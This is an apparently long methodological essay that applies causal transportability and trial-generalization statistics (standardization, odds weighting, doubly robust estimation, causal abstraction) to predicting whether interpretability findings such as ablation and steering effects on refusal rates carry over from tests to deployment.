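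The effect in New York is P(y | do(t), s), where s means that the population is New York. The effect is transportable if the rules of do-calculus can turn this into an expression in which no term contains both do and s. Terms with do but no s come from the trial in Los Angeles, and terms with s but no do come from observing New Yorkers. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, contrasts separating do from s with the usual purpose of the calculus, which is to remove do altogether.

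The biomarker formula takes three steps:

P(y | do(t), s)
= Σ_z P(y | do(t), z, s) P(z | do(t), s)
= Σ_z P(y | do(t), z) P(z | do(t), s), by Rule 1, because z is S-admissible
= Σ_z P(y | do(t), z) P(z | t, s), by Rule 2, because t and z have no hidden common cause.

The last factor is P*(z | t), which researchers can estimate from New Yorkers who chose the drug for themselves.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) proved in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* that the rules are complete for causal effects. So if no sequence of steps separates do from s, no formula exists without further assumptions or data. Their algorithm returns the formula or identifies the part of the diagram that rules one out.

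The smallest diagram with no formula has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden factor that influences both, and S pointing at the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl prove this with a pair of models, which can be illustrated with a drug in two cities. In each city, half the people have a hidden trait that makes them take the drug, and nobody else takes it. In Los Angeles, people fall ill if they have the trait or take the drug, but not both. So nobody who chooses freely falls ill, but half of each arm of the randomized trial does. In New York, everybody falls ill.

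Perhaps the rule in New York is the reverse, so that people fall ill when they have both the trait and the drug, or neither. Or perhaps everyone there falls ill whether or not they take the drug. If the whole city took the drug, half the people would fall ill in the first case and all of them in the second. Both explanations fit all the data from the trial and from New York's records, so we can't tell which is right by collecting more of either kind.

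This can happen even when S doesn't point at the outcome. If a hidden factor influenced both who took the drug and how the biomarker changed, the biomarker version would have no formula either. Researchers would then need a second trial in New York, but it would only have to measure the biomarker.

Later work extends the theory. *General Transportability* (Lee, Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) combines experiments and observations from several populations, and *Counterfactual Transportability* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a complete algorithm for counterfactual questions.

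### A network with fixed weights

Now replace the treatment with h, the activation that a researcher sets, and let x be the full input to the network, including the system prompt, earlier turns and retrieved documents. The network's diagram has the arrows x → h, h → y and x → y. It needs the arrow x → y because the input also reaches the output y by routes that bypass h.

If the weights and the surrounding software are the same in deployment as in the tests, h and y have the same mechanisms in both, and S points only at x. Setting h removes the arrow x → h. The one remaining path from S to the output is S → x → y, and conditioning on x blocks it. The full input is therefore S-admissible, and

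P*(y | do(h), x) = P(y | do(h), x).

This holds exactly for every input, and so for any deployment distribution, because the same program is running on the same input with the same change. If the model samples its output, the two sides are the same distribution, although individual outputs can differ. The same argument applies to steering.

The average over deployment then follows from the formula for age, with the input in place of age:

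P*(y | do(h)) = Σ_x P(y | do(h), x) P*(x).

### Summaries of the input

Researchers can't report or use a separate result for every input. They sort inputs by a summary z, such as topic, language or sentence template, and report the effect for each value of z. Because z is computed from x, the effect in deployment can be worked out as follows:

P*(y | do(h), z)
= Σ_x P*(y | do(h), x, z) P*(x | do(h), z)
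= Σ_x P*(y | do(h), x) P*(x | z)
= Σ_x P(y | do(h), x) P*(x | z).

The second line averages over all inputs with the summary z. The third line drops z from the first factor, because the summary adds no information once the full input is known. It also drops do(h) from the second factor, because changing an activation can't change an input that has already arrived. (In a conversation, changing an activation can change the user's next message, so each request has to count as a separate input.) The last line uses the exact result for full inputs.

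In the tests, the corresponding value is Σ_x P(y | do(h), x) P(x | z). The two are sure to be equal under either of two conditions:

- the effect depends on x only through z, or
- inputs with the same summary have the same distribution in both settings, P*(x | z) = P(x | z).

If neither condition holds, the values can be equal only by coincidence.

In the three-neuron network, if z records only whether the second number is larger, the pairs (3, 5) and (1, 9) have the same summary, but setting Y₂ to 0 has an effect of −1 on the first pair and −4 on the second. If z records the difference x₂ − x₁ instead, all pairs with the same summary have the same effect, so results for each difference hold for any mix of positive pairs.

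Strictly, even the difference isn't S-admissible, because the output under the intervention still depends on more than z. With Y₂ set to 0, the output is 4 for (3, 5) and 11 for (10, 12). S-admissibility guarantees that the whole distribution of outputs carries over for each value of z. Predicting an average effect requires only that the difference between the outputs with and without the intervention carries over.

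When researchers compare only a single average, test and deployment results can agree by coincidence. Suppose a steering vector raises the refusal rate by 60 points for direct requests, 20 for role-play and 40 for requests in code, but the summary describes each request only as being about weapons. With a test mix of 40%, 40% and 20%, the average effect is 40 points. With a deployment mix of 10%, 10% and 80%, it is also 40, which looks like a successful replication. If role-play later rises to 60% and code falls to 30%, the average drops to 30 points, although the vector has not changed.

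### The language-skill case again

The formula for a summary has the same form as the formula for language skill. The full input corresponds to age, because it determines how the network responds, and the summary corresponds to skill. Since S points at the input, the closest match is the version of the example in which New York's people are older. Two prompts labelled "weapons, English" may still differ, just as two equally skilled people may differ in age.

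The other explanation for New York also has a counterpart. Suppose a team labels the test prompts by hand, while a classifier that applies the label "harmful" more freely labels the deployment logs. S then points at z. If the inputs have the same distribution in both settings, the unadjusted average from the tests is correct, and reweighting by the label introduces an error. A researcher who sees only that the share of "harmful" prompts has risen can't tell whether the prompts or the labelling changed. Labelling a sample of the test prompts with the classifier would help to distinguish these cases.

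*Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim) proves a closely related result for prediction without interventions. In its setting, a label depends on a list of binary features in the same way in every population, but the mix of features varies. Suppose there are three features, and a summary records only how many are present. When exactly one is present, the probability of the label is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on which one it is. Among cases with a count of one, the probability of the label in a new population can then be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, and unlimited data from the old population wouldn't narrow that range.

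Another summary in the same example avoids this problem. It multiplies each feature by a random number and adds the results, so almost surely no two lists of features give the same total. Since the full list can be recovered from the total, predictions based on the total also hold in deployment. But a summary that discards nothing doesn't help a researcher who needs to group inputs. More detailed summaries generally make it more plausible that inputs with the same value respond alike, but they leave fewer test inputs for each value, which makes the weights harder to estimate.

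Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also cover the case where no diagram is available. They assume that any mechanism that is the same across several source populations is also the same in the target. Under this assumption, they show that if the relation between summary and label is the same in all the sources, it also holds in the target. Their example is a classifier for photographs of cats and dogs in a room, with data from spring and summer and a target in autumn. If the room's lighting works the same way in spring and summer, they assume that it will work that way in autumn too.

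An interpretability researcher could use the same idea by measuring the effect for each value of z on several sets of prompts from different sources. If the effect at the same value of z differs between sets, z leaves out something that changes the effect. Agreement is weaker evidence when the sets are alike, because three sets written from similar templates might agree and still reveal little about the effect on real users' prompts.

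### Known functions and inputs nobody can list

A network is much easier to study than a city, because researchers know every function in it and can run it on any input they have. They can measure the effect directly on requests already in the logs, so they don't need a transport formula for those. Once they have recorded the full input, the only hidden factors that could influence both h and y are random numbers, which the software can also record.

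Transport matters for inputs the researcher doesn't have, such as future requests, private conversations the developer isn't allowed to read, and attacks nobody has written yet. It also matters when measuring the outcome is expensive. If two people must read every reply, a developer may be able to afford ratings for a few thousand requests but can label millions by topic.

Knowing all the functions is of limited help for these inputs, because the sum over x contains far more prompts than anyone could run and P*(x | z) is unknown. Nobody can derive a sufficient summary for a large language model by algebra, as one can for the three-neuron network. That a summary of its inputs is good enough therefore remains an assumption to test, much as it is for patients.

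Knowing something about a network's structure can reduce what researchers need to assume. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their conditions as a worst case, in which any variable might change the size of the effect, and note that more results carry over if researchers assume that certain variables don't interact. For example, adding 2 to Y₃ in the small network has the same effect on every pair of positive numbers, so the average effect is the same for any mix of pairs and researchers need no summary.

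### When the weights differ

Developers often fine-tune or compress a model after researchers have studied it. S then points to internal variables as well as the input. Let r be the other activations at the same depth as h, so that the input x affects the output y only through h and r. The arrows are x → h, x → r, h → y and r → y. Where the change occurs determines which findings still hold for a given full input.

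| Weights that changed | New arrow | What carries over for the same input |
|---|---|---|
| Those that compute h | S → h | The output when h is set to a constant |
| Those that compute the other activations | S → r | The output when h is set to a constant, but only where r also has the same value |
| Those between h and the output | S → y | Nothing that old tests can establish |

The first row follows from Pearl and Bareinboim's general result that researchers can ignore a selection node if it points only at the treatment. Suppose an update to the three-neuron network changes only the function for Y₂, which becomes ReLU(2x₂ − x₁). For the pair (3, 5), setting Y₂ to 0 still gives an output of 4. But the output without the intervention has risen from 5 to 7.5, so the effect of the ablation is now −3.5 instead of −1. A researcher can calculate the new effect from the old intervention result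 and one ordinary run of the new model.

Steering doesn't have this protection, because it adds to h instead of replacing it. Adding 2 to Y₂ gave an output of 6 for (3, 5) before the update and gives 8.5 afterwards. Steering still raises the output by 1, but only because this small network is linear in Y₂.

If the weights after h change, the case resembles that of the drug and the hidden trait, because the input influences both h and y, and S points at y. Recording the input doesn't solve the problem. Without an intervention, the network always gives h the same value for a given input, so the new model's logs can't be used to learn what would happen if h had another value on that input. Anyone with the new weights can repeat the intervention, which researchers in New York could not do. An outside researcher who has only the old weights and the new model's outputs can't repeat it either.

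A change in sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, also makes S point at y. Here the changed function is simple and known. For a single next token, a researcher can apply the new temperature to the scores that the model gave each token under the intervention in the old tests. This isn't enough for longer replies, because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next.

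### Use in interpretability so far

Joshi and colleagues propose transportability as a theory of when changes to a model will generalize. One application is model editing, in which a developer alters weights to change a particular fact or behaviour. Edits often revert when somebody rephrases the prompt, and Joshi and colleagues call these failures predictable consequences of unexamined transport assumptions. They ask whether formal criteria could show, before an edit, which prompts it should work on, and whether developers could design edits whose effects carry over to new prompts.

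The diagram for fixed weights applies to an edit if we treat the edit as the intervention. The edit has the same effect on a given full prompt in the tests and in deployment. If it works on one phrasing but not on another, its effect varies among prompts that all fit the summary "asks about this fact". We can use the theory to identify the assumption that failed, which was that phrasing doesn't matter. Predicting which phrasings will fail also requires some knowledge of how the edited weights process them, so calling these failures "predictable" from the theory alone seems too strong.

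Their example for steering is a vector that makes GPT-4 more honest on one set of prompts. They ask whether it would also work on other kinds of prompts, on other models, and in deployment conditions not seen during development. These changes put S in different places. New kinds of prompts affect only x. Deployment conditions can affect x, through a new system prompt, or y, through a new sampling method. Switching to another model may change every mechanism. The other model may also have no counterpart to h, in which case the two models don't share a causal diagram and the basic definition doesn't apply.

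Joshi and colleagues write that interpretability research has largely not adopted these tools, and this still appears true. A limited search of work from 2026 found no paper with a selection diagram of a network's internals, though one may exist. Lin and Liu ask for explicit assumptions but deliberately don't require researchers to adopt the do-calculus or any other causal framework. Hu and colleagues want researchers to test which parts of a mechanism stay the same across conditions, which is the information a selection diagram records. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed generalization as one of the field's open problems.

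The closest recent work may be *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026). Causal abstraction is the theory of when one causal model faithfully represents another, and Geiger and colleagues use it to relate networks to high-level models. Felekis and colleagues treat transport as a special case of abstraction, in which the two models have the same variables and level of detail but differ in some known mechanisms. They look for a single map from the source model to the target model. If an exact map exists, it carries over every causal effect at once. Otherwise, an approximate map gives a range for each effect.

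Felekis and colleagues developed the method partly for cases where no data from the target exist, so that even a valid transport formula can't be evaluated. Developers are in this position before they release a model. In tests on simulated data and an ecological dataset, its ranges contained the true effects as long as the researchers allowed for a large enough difference between source and target. They haven't tried it on a neural network, which would have far more variables.

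## Adjusting for a different mix of inputs

To predict an effect in deployment from test results with a transport formula, a researcher needs to know the effect for each kind of input in the tests and how common each kind is in deployment. Medical statisticians have developed methods for doing this with trial data since about 2010, and most of these methods work for prompts with little change.

### Standardization

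Suppose a researcher ablates a direction in a language model's activations. The ablation lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests by 0.60 on short prompts and by 0.20 on long ones (these numbers are invented). Short prompts make up 80% of the tests, so the average drop is

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.52.

In deployment only 30% of such requests are short. If prompts of the same length respond alike in both settings, the average drop there is

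0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.32.

Length is an effect modifier here, a property of inputs on which the size of the effect depends. Statisticians call this calculation standardization, and it is the same one that adjusted for age in New York. With D(z) for the average drop among test prompts with summary z, it becomes

D* = Σ_z D(z) P*(z).

Now suppose the effect on long prompts also depends on language. In the test, it was 0.25 for long prompts in English and zero for those in other languages. English made up 80% of the long test prompts, so the average was the 0.20 that the researcher recorded. In deployment, only 20% of the long prompts are in English.

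| Prompts | Drop in refusal | Share of tests | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.60 | 80% | 30% |
| Long, English | 0.25 | 16% | 14% |
| Long, other languages | 0 | 4% | 56% |

The effect on long prompts in deployment is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the true average is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215. Adjusting for length lowered the estimate from 0.52 to 0.32, which is still about 50% above the true average.

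Buchanan, Hudgens and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials using Inverse Probability of Sampling Weights*, got a similar result in simulated trials. Two variables influenced both who joined the trial and how well the treatment worked, and adjusting for only one of them removed about half of the error. The confidence intervals also contained the true effect less often than they should have, so an analyst would have been overconfident in a wrong answer. Partial adjustment can also make a correct estimate wrong, as it did in the language-skill example from the previous section.

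A team may know the language of every test prompt but have logs that record only length. It can then leave the unknown share as a variable. If p is the share of long deployment prompts in English, the average drop is

0.18 + 0.175p,

which runs from 0.18 to 0.355. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* develops this approach for clinical trials, starting from a simple linear model like this one. It works only for modifiers that somebody thought to record in the tests.

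Whether a property modifies an effect can also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose an ablation halves the refusal rate for every type of request, from 0.90 to 0.45 for direct requests and from 0.40 to 0.20 for role-play. The type of request then modifies the difference (0.45 against 0.20) but not the ratio. A researcher who assumes the ratio is constant can calculate the difference in deployment from the refusal rate without the ablation, which the logs contain. This assumption needs as much checking as any other. According to *Transporting*, a primer for epidemiologists, medical researchers used to rely on it to extrapolate absolute effects.

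### What has to be true

Standardization gives the right answer under three main assumptions. *Generalizing trial evidence to target populations in non-nested designs* (Li, Buchanan and Cole, 2021) states them for trials whose participants and target population come from separate samples.

The most demanding condition is conditional exchangeability. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, how a person would respond to the drug must be unrelated to whether they joined the trial. For prompts, this means that test and deployment prompts with the same z have the same average effect. As the previous section showed, a summary can omit an effect modifier if its mix within each value of z stays the same. Omitting language caused an error in the example because the mix of languages among long prompts changed.

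Overlap requires that every kind of input found in deployment also occurs in the tests (P(z) > 0 wherever P*(z) > 0). Medical trials often fail this requirement because of their entry rules. Buchanan and colleagues cite a review of 20 AIDS trials whose entry rules would have excluded between 28% and 68% of the HIV-positive women in a large study of American women with or at risk of HIV, depending on the trial. Interpretability researchers also exclude inputs when they write every prompt from a template or discard prompts that the model gets wrong. Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of input they never tested, which need the bounds and extra assumptions discussed in a later section.

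The treatment must also be the same in both settings. Li, Buchanan and Cole give the example of a trial in which patients receive counselling about taking their pills, while patients in ordinary care do not. A steering vector with frozen numbers meets this condition automatically, but a mean ablation does not if the mean is recomputed. The same assumption covers interference between subjects, as when one person's vaccination protects a neighbour. A similar effect occurs with a chatbot when a refusal makes a user rephrase.

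A researcher can check overlap, but not exchangeability, by comparing the recorded features of the two sets of inputs, because exchangeability concerns differences in features that nobody recorded. Adding features to the summary makes exchangeability more plausible but reduces overlap.

In a clinical trial, each patient receives either the drug or the control treatment, so chance can put healthier people in one group. Li, Buchanan and Cole show that it can help to estimate the probability of treatment from the data, even when the trial's designers fixed it in advance, because the estimate corrects for these chance differences. Ablation experiments don't need this correction, because the researcher runs every prompt both with and without the ablation.

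### Weighting by the odds

Instead of averaging within groups, a researcher can give each test prompt a weight, so that the weighted test set has the same mix as deployment. *Standardizing to specific target populations in distributed networks and multisite pharmacoepidemiologic studies* gives the usual recipe. The analyst pools the study and target samples, estimates each member's odds of being in the study from z, and weights each study member by the inverse:

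wᵢ = 1 / odds(test | zᵢ).

With dᵢ for the drop in refusal on test prompt i, the estimate is

D* = Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

In a pool of 1,000 test prompts and 1,000 logged deployment prompts, 800 of the short prompts come from the tests and 300 from the logs. The odds that a short prompt comes from the tests are therefore 800/300, and its weight is the inverse, 0.375. For long prompts, the odds are 200/700 and the weight is 3.5. The weighted average is (800 × 0.375 × 0.60 + 200 × 3.5 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 0.32, the same as before.

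With two groups, weighting has no advantage over standardization. Weighting becomes useful when z has many features and most combinations of them occur only once or twice. The researcher then fits a model, often a logistic regression, to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, and takes the odds from that model. The researcher needs the features of deployment prompts but doesn't have to measure any effects in deployment.

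Buchanan and colleagues weight by the inverse of the *probability* of being in the trial, which is correct for their problem because trial participants belong to the target population. When the trial is tiny compared with the population, these weights are nearly the same as the odds weights. The two differ for the 2,000 pooled prompts, where inverse probabilities would give weights of 1.375 and 4.5 and an estimate of 0.42, the average for test and deployment prompts together. A developer who wants to know about deployment alone should use the odds.

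Large weights make an estimate less precise. Survey statisticians summarise the loss as an effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Weighting by length reduces the 1,000 test prompts to the equivalent of about 390. Weighting by length and language removes the remaining error, but the 40 long prompts in other languages then get a weight of 14 each. Together they make up more than half of the total weight, and the effective sample size falls to about 124.

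A trialist usually has to accept this, because recruiting more patients is slow and expensive, but a researcher studying a network can often run several hundred more long prompts in other languages. Weights are therefore useful for planning tests as well as for correcting their results. If one kind of prompt has a weight of 14, adding more prompts of that kind would improve the test set most.

Splitting a continuous quantity such as prompt length into "short" and "long" can bias the adjusted estimate. Prompts of 600 and 60,000 tokens may both count as long, and deployment may contain far more of the 60,000-token prompts. Buchanan and colleagues compared individual weights with a method that sorts people into a few bands by their estimated probability of joining the trial. When the underlying variable was continuous, the banded estimate was biased and its confidence intervals performed poorly,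 probably because people still differed within each band. Individual weights gave nearly unbiased estimates from the same data.

### Doubly robust estimation

Standardization with many features needs a model that predicts the effect from z, whereas weighting needs a model of how test and deployment prompts differ. Either model may be wrong. Doubly robust estimators combine them and, given enough data, get the right answer if at least one is correct. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018), developed several versions for trials. For prompts, one version is

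D* = (1/m) Σ_j D̂(z_j) + Σᵢ wᵢ(dᵢ − D̂(zᵢ)) / Σᵢ wᵢ.

The first sum averages the predicted drops D̂ over the m deployment prompts. The second averages the prediction errors over the test prompts, weighted to match deployment. If the predictions are too high for the kinds of prompt common in deployment, the second sum lowers the estimate.

Suppose the researcher overlooks length and predicts a drop of 0.52 for every prompt. This is 0.08 too low for short prompts and 0.32 too high for long ones. With correct weights, the second term is 0.3 × 0.08 − 0.7 × 0.32 = −0.20, which brings the estimate back to 0.32. The table gives the other combinations.

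| Predicted drop | Weights | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on length | Depend on length | 0.32 |
| Depends on length | All equal | 0.32 |
| 0.52 for every prompt | Depend on length | 0.32 |
| 0.52 for every prompt | All equal | 0.52 |

None of the rows contains the true value of 0.215. Double robustness protects against a badly fitted model of the recorded features, but not against a feature missing from both models. The two simpler methods can't correct for a missing feature either, so agreement between them is no evidence that the list of features is complete. If they disagree, at least one model is wrong or overlap is poor.

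### The ACTG 320 trial

The best-known early application was to ACTG 320, a trial of HIV drugs. The trial randomly assigned 1,156 patients to two older drugs, either alone or with a protease inhibitor, which blocks an enzyme the virus needs. About 11% of patients in the group without the inhibitor developed AIDS or died, compared with 6% in the group with it.

In *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, Cole and Stuart (2010) estimated what the effect would have been among people in the United States who became infected in 2006. They weighted the trial's participants to match that population in age, sex and race. They reported the results as hazard ratios, which here are the rate of AIDS or death with the third drug divided by the rate without it.

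| | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| In the trial | 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.77 |
| After weighting | 0.57 | 0.33 to 1.00 |

The estimated benefit shrank only a little, but the interval now extends to 1.00, the value for no effect. The interval is about 30% wider on the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for ratios. A trial with roughly 40% fewer patients would have produced an interval of that width.

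The weighted result also assumes that age, sex and race are the only traits that materially change the drug's relative benefit. The trial enrolled only people with 200 or fewer CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood. HIV destroys these immune cells, and most newly infected people still have many more of them. If the drug's relative benefit depends on how far the disease has advanced, weighting by age, sex and race cannot correct for that, and the trial has no data on patients at the earlier stage. The weighted interval does not account for this possibility, so 0.57 is best read as an estimate of what the trial would have found in patients at the same stage of disease but with a different mix of age, sex and race.

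### Finding effect modifiers in a network

The search for effect modifiers begins with the effect on each prompt, because an average hides them. An ablation that lowers refusal by 0.20 on average might lower it by 0.30 on nine tenths of the prompts and raise it by 0.70 on the rest. If prompts of the second kind made up half of deployment, the ablation would raise refusal by 0.20 there. Large effects in opposite directions can also average to zero, and a researcher who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the component doesn't matter.

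With the individual effects in hand, the researcher can split them by properties that are likely to differ in deployment:

- the template or phrasing of the prompt
- its language
- its length
- the position of the important words, such as whether the harmful request comes first or after several pages of text

The position of the request is easy to overlook because test prompts from a single template always put it in the same place. For example, an ablation applied only at the last token may work in every test because every prompt ends with the request.

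Researchers can change a prompt's language or length, whereas trialists can compare older and younger patients but can't change a patient's age. For example, a researcher can take 200 requests, translate each into five languages, pad each to several lengths, and measure the effect on every version. Because the underlying requests stay the same, any difference between versions comes from the rewriting and not from a different mix of topics. The rewritten prompts may still differ from what real users write, so researchers also need samples of real prompts.

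Another candidate is the component's own activation in an ordinary run. In the three-neuron network from the first section, setting Y₂ to 0 changes the output by exactly −½Y₂, so the effect can be calculated from the ordinary value of Y₂. In a large model the relation will be looser, because later components can compensate for the change or amplify it. But a developer can record this activation on logged traffic without intervening on the model, which makes it a convenient feature for standardization. If the activation is usually near zero in deployment, a zero ablation that had a large effect in the tests will probably have little effect there.

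Researchers can also search automatically for subgroups in which the effect has the opposite sign, but such searches easily turn up false patterns. With 40 subgroups and no real differences among them, about two would look significant at the 5% level by chance. One remedy is to search half of the prompts, then measure the effect in the chosen subgroups again on the other half.

### Real differences and sampling noise

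In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the effect of patching an edge, a connection between two components, varies from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 Small. They computed each edge's effect exactly for each prompt in two standard tasks, indirect object identification and "greater than" (completing a sentence with a year later than one already mentioned). Even within a single narrow task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean.

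How much this matters for deployment depends on what the variation goes with. Let w(x) = P*(x)/P(x) be the ideal weight for input x. If the tests cover everything in deployment, the change in the average effect is the covariance between weight and effect:

E*[e] − E[e] = Cov(w, e) = ρ × SD(w) × SD(e),

where ρ is the correlation between them and all the terms on the right refer to the test distribution. In the refusal example, the length weights have a standard deviation of 1.25, the effects by length have one of 0.16, and the correlation is −1, which gives the drop from 0.52 to 0.32. For an edge whose effect has a standard deviation of half its mean, the same weights could change the average by as much as 62% of its original value. They could also leave it unchanged, if the variation has nothing to do with what differs in deployment. The finding by Méloux and colleagues shows that there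 is room for large changes but not that they will happen.

Computing exact effects takes too long for most circuit researchers, so they use gradient-based approximations such as edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from a few runs. With that method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The extra variation comes from the approximation, not from differences in the model's behaviour across prompts.

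Méloux and colleagues then asked how stable whole circuits are. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of the larger Llama-3.2-1B, and added a third task, subject-verb agreement. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either.

| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap between circuits | Mean rate at which a circuit's answer differs from the model's |
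|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same dataset with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same general kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Rephrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Resampling the original prompts disturbed the circuits more than rephrasing them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording, but that the exact list of edges depends on sampling noise. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they didn't rephrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, which had some of the highest error rates in their tests on Llama. That omission may account for part of the difference.

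The resampling figure is more useful for comparing tests with deployment. Suppose a researcher finds one circuit on test prompts and another on deployment prompts, and the two overlap by 0.6. If circuits found on two resamples of the *same* test prompts overlap by only 0.56, the difference between test and deployment may be noise rather than a sign that the model uses a different mechanism in deployment. The researcher needs that baseline before looking for an effect modifier to explain the difference.

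The method of analysis can matter even more than the prompts. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one choice of settings for the "greater than" task produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit across seven configurations. Comparisons between test and deployment therefore need identical settings. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. The average in their own experiments does not meet this standard. They also note that the measure counts every edge equally, so overlap could be low even if a stable core survives and only minor edges change. Predicting the effect of ablating one specified component avoids much of the problem, because there are no edges to select and averaging over more prompts steadily reduces the noise.

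### Supporting factors

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright object to relying on such adjustments. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), they argue that a treatment produces its effect only together with other factors, which they call supporting factors. A trial measures the average effect given whatever supporting factors its participants had. It doesn't identify those factors, and researchers can't be sure that their list of covariates includes them all. If every participant has a certain factor, the trial data can't show that it matters.

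Cartwright's standard example, from her book with Jeremy Hardie, *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The programme taught mothers how to feed their young children and provided extra food, and malnutrition fell. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little or no effect. In many of the Bangladeshi households, the husband did the shopping and the mother-in-law decided who ate what, so teaching the mother changed little. Some families also replaced the child's normal meals with the extra food.

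An analyst who reweighted the results from Tamil Nadu by the children's age, weight and family income would have wrongly predicted success in Bangladesh. Mothers' control over food was so common in Tamil Nadu that few people would have thought to record it. In hindsight, a better description of what worked is "teach whoever controls the child's food", which applies in both places, but finding it required knowing how households worked in each.

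The same thing could happen with the refusal direction. If every test prompt had been in English, splitting the effects by length, topic and template would not have revealed that language matters. A system prompt that was the same in every test could also be a supporting factor.

Defenders of adjustment can grant all of this. Reweighting still requires the analyst to state which features are assumed to be enough. Pearl and Bareinboim expect such statements to attract criticism, which is an advantage here. If an analyst claims that the effect depends only on length, readers can ask whether anyone tried other languages. A researcher who reports an average of 0.52 and calls it general makes a stronger assumption, that nothing modifies the effect, but gives readers less to question.

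Researchers can also test the predictions of an explicit assumption when they have some outcomes from the target. Elliott, Carrol and colleagues did this in *Using Synergies between Survey Statistics and Causal Inference to Improve Transportability* for a British trial of a catheter that monitors the heart in intensive care. The trial covered 1,013 patients, and the target was 1,052 patients who received the catheter in ordinary care. The estimated effect on the risk of death in hospital was −4.3 percentage points in the trial (95% interval −9.5 to 1.0), 0.2 after weighting (−4.2 to 4.4 in one version), and 6.8 with a method based on predicting outcomes (−1.2 to 14.8).

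The target data included outcomes for patients with the catheter, so Elliott and colleagues compared these with the outcomes their model predicted from the trial, and found an average difference of 8.4 points. They took this as a sign that trial patients did better than similar patients elsewhere, even after adjustment, although a difference of this size could well be due to chance. The comparison tested only half of the assumption, because the target data included no comparable patients without the catheter.

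A developer with access to the logs can test whether adjusting for length is enough. The adjustment predicts that the ablation will lower the refusal rate on long deployment prompts by 0.20. If the developer runs 100 of these prompts with and without the ablation, and refusals fall by 5 rather than the predicted 20, then some other factor also matters. Splitting the results by language would identify it.

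Deaton and Cartwright's objection is weaker for networks in another respect. A supporting factor in Bangladesh could be anything about a household or its surroundings. In a network with fixed weights and software, everything that can modify an intervention's effect is in the full input, so the researcher can vary parts of it, such as the system prompt or the language, to see what happens. But the objection still holds for inputs that nobody has collected. A new style of attack may lack some feature that every logged prompt shared, and neither the weights in the adjustment nor a check on last month's logs would reveal this.

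## Checking that the simplified account still describes the network

Standardization and weighting predict a single number, the average effect of one intervention. But people usually want a high-level model, such as "find the name that appears only once and output it", to predict how the network will respond to inputs and interventions nobody has tried. These predictions can fail even if every measured effect was correct, because details that the model omits may matter in the new cases even though they didn't matter in the tests.

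### Causal abstraction

A high-level model is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two have matching results. To make this precise, Geiger and colleagues start from an alignment, which gives each high-level variable its own group of neurons and a rule for translating the group's activations into a value of that variable. No neuron belongs to two groups, and some may belong to none. Write τ for the translation of the network's state and ω for the translation of interventions. The high-level model H is a constructive abstraction of the network N if

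τ(N after i) = H after ω(i)

for every intervention i that the alignment can translate. Someone who intervenes on the network and translates the result must get the same answer as someone who translates the intervention and then runs the high-level model.

Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values, as when crimson and scarlet both become "red". Dropping variables and merging values discard information. In an exact abstraction, the discarded details (the background variables) never affect what the high-level model predicts.

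### An interchange intervention step by step

Researchers test an alignment with interchange interventions, in which they patch values from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. A natural high-level model has two intermediate variables, E₁ for whether the first pair matches and E₂ for whether the second does, and outputs True if E₁ and E₂ are the same.

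The following network is a simplified version of one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. It receives each shape as a number: 1 for a triangle, 2 for a square and 3 for a pentagon. For the input (a, b, c, d), it computes

- p = |a − b|
- q = |c − d|
- s = |p − q| − 0.9(p + q)

and outputs False if s is positive and True otherwise. The alignment matches p with E₁ and q with E₂, and translates zero as "match" and any other value as "no match". One test of E₁ goes as follows:

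1. Run the network on the base input (1, 1, 1, 2). Here p = 0, q = 1 and s = 0.1, so the output is False.
2. Run it on the source input (2, 1, 1, 1) and record p = 1. The output is again False.
3. Run the base input again, but set p to 1. Now p and q are both 1 and s = −1.8, so the output is True.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model. The source's first pair doesn't match and neither does the base's second pair, so the model predicts True.

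The two outputs agree, so the swap succeeds. Since both inputs give False on their own, the swap can't have succeeded by copying the source's answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs. Swapping p succeeds for every pair, so the accuracy is 100%.

### What a perfect score covers

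Geiger and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy as an average over interventions drawn from a probability distribution that the researcher chooses. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high score is evidence that the alignment works for the pairs the researcher tested, but doesn't prove that the abstraction is exact.

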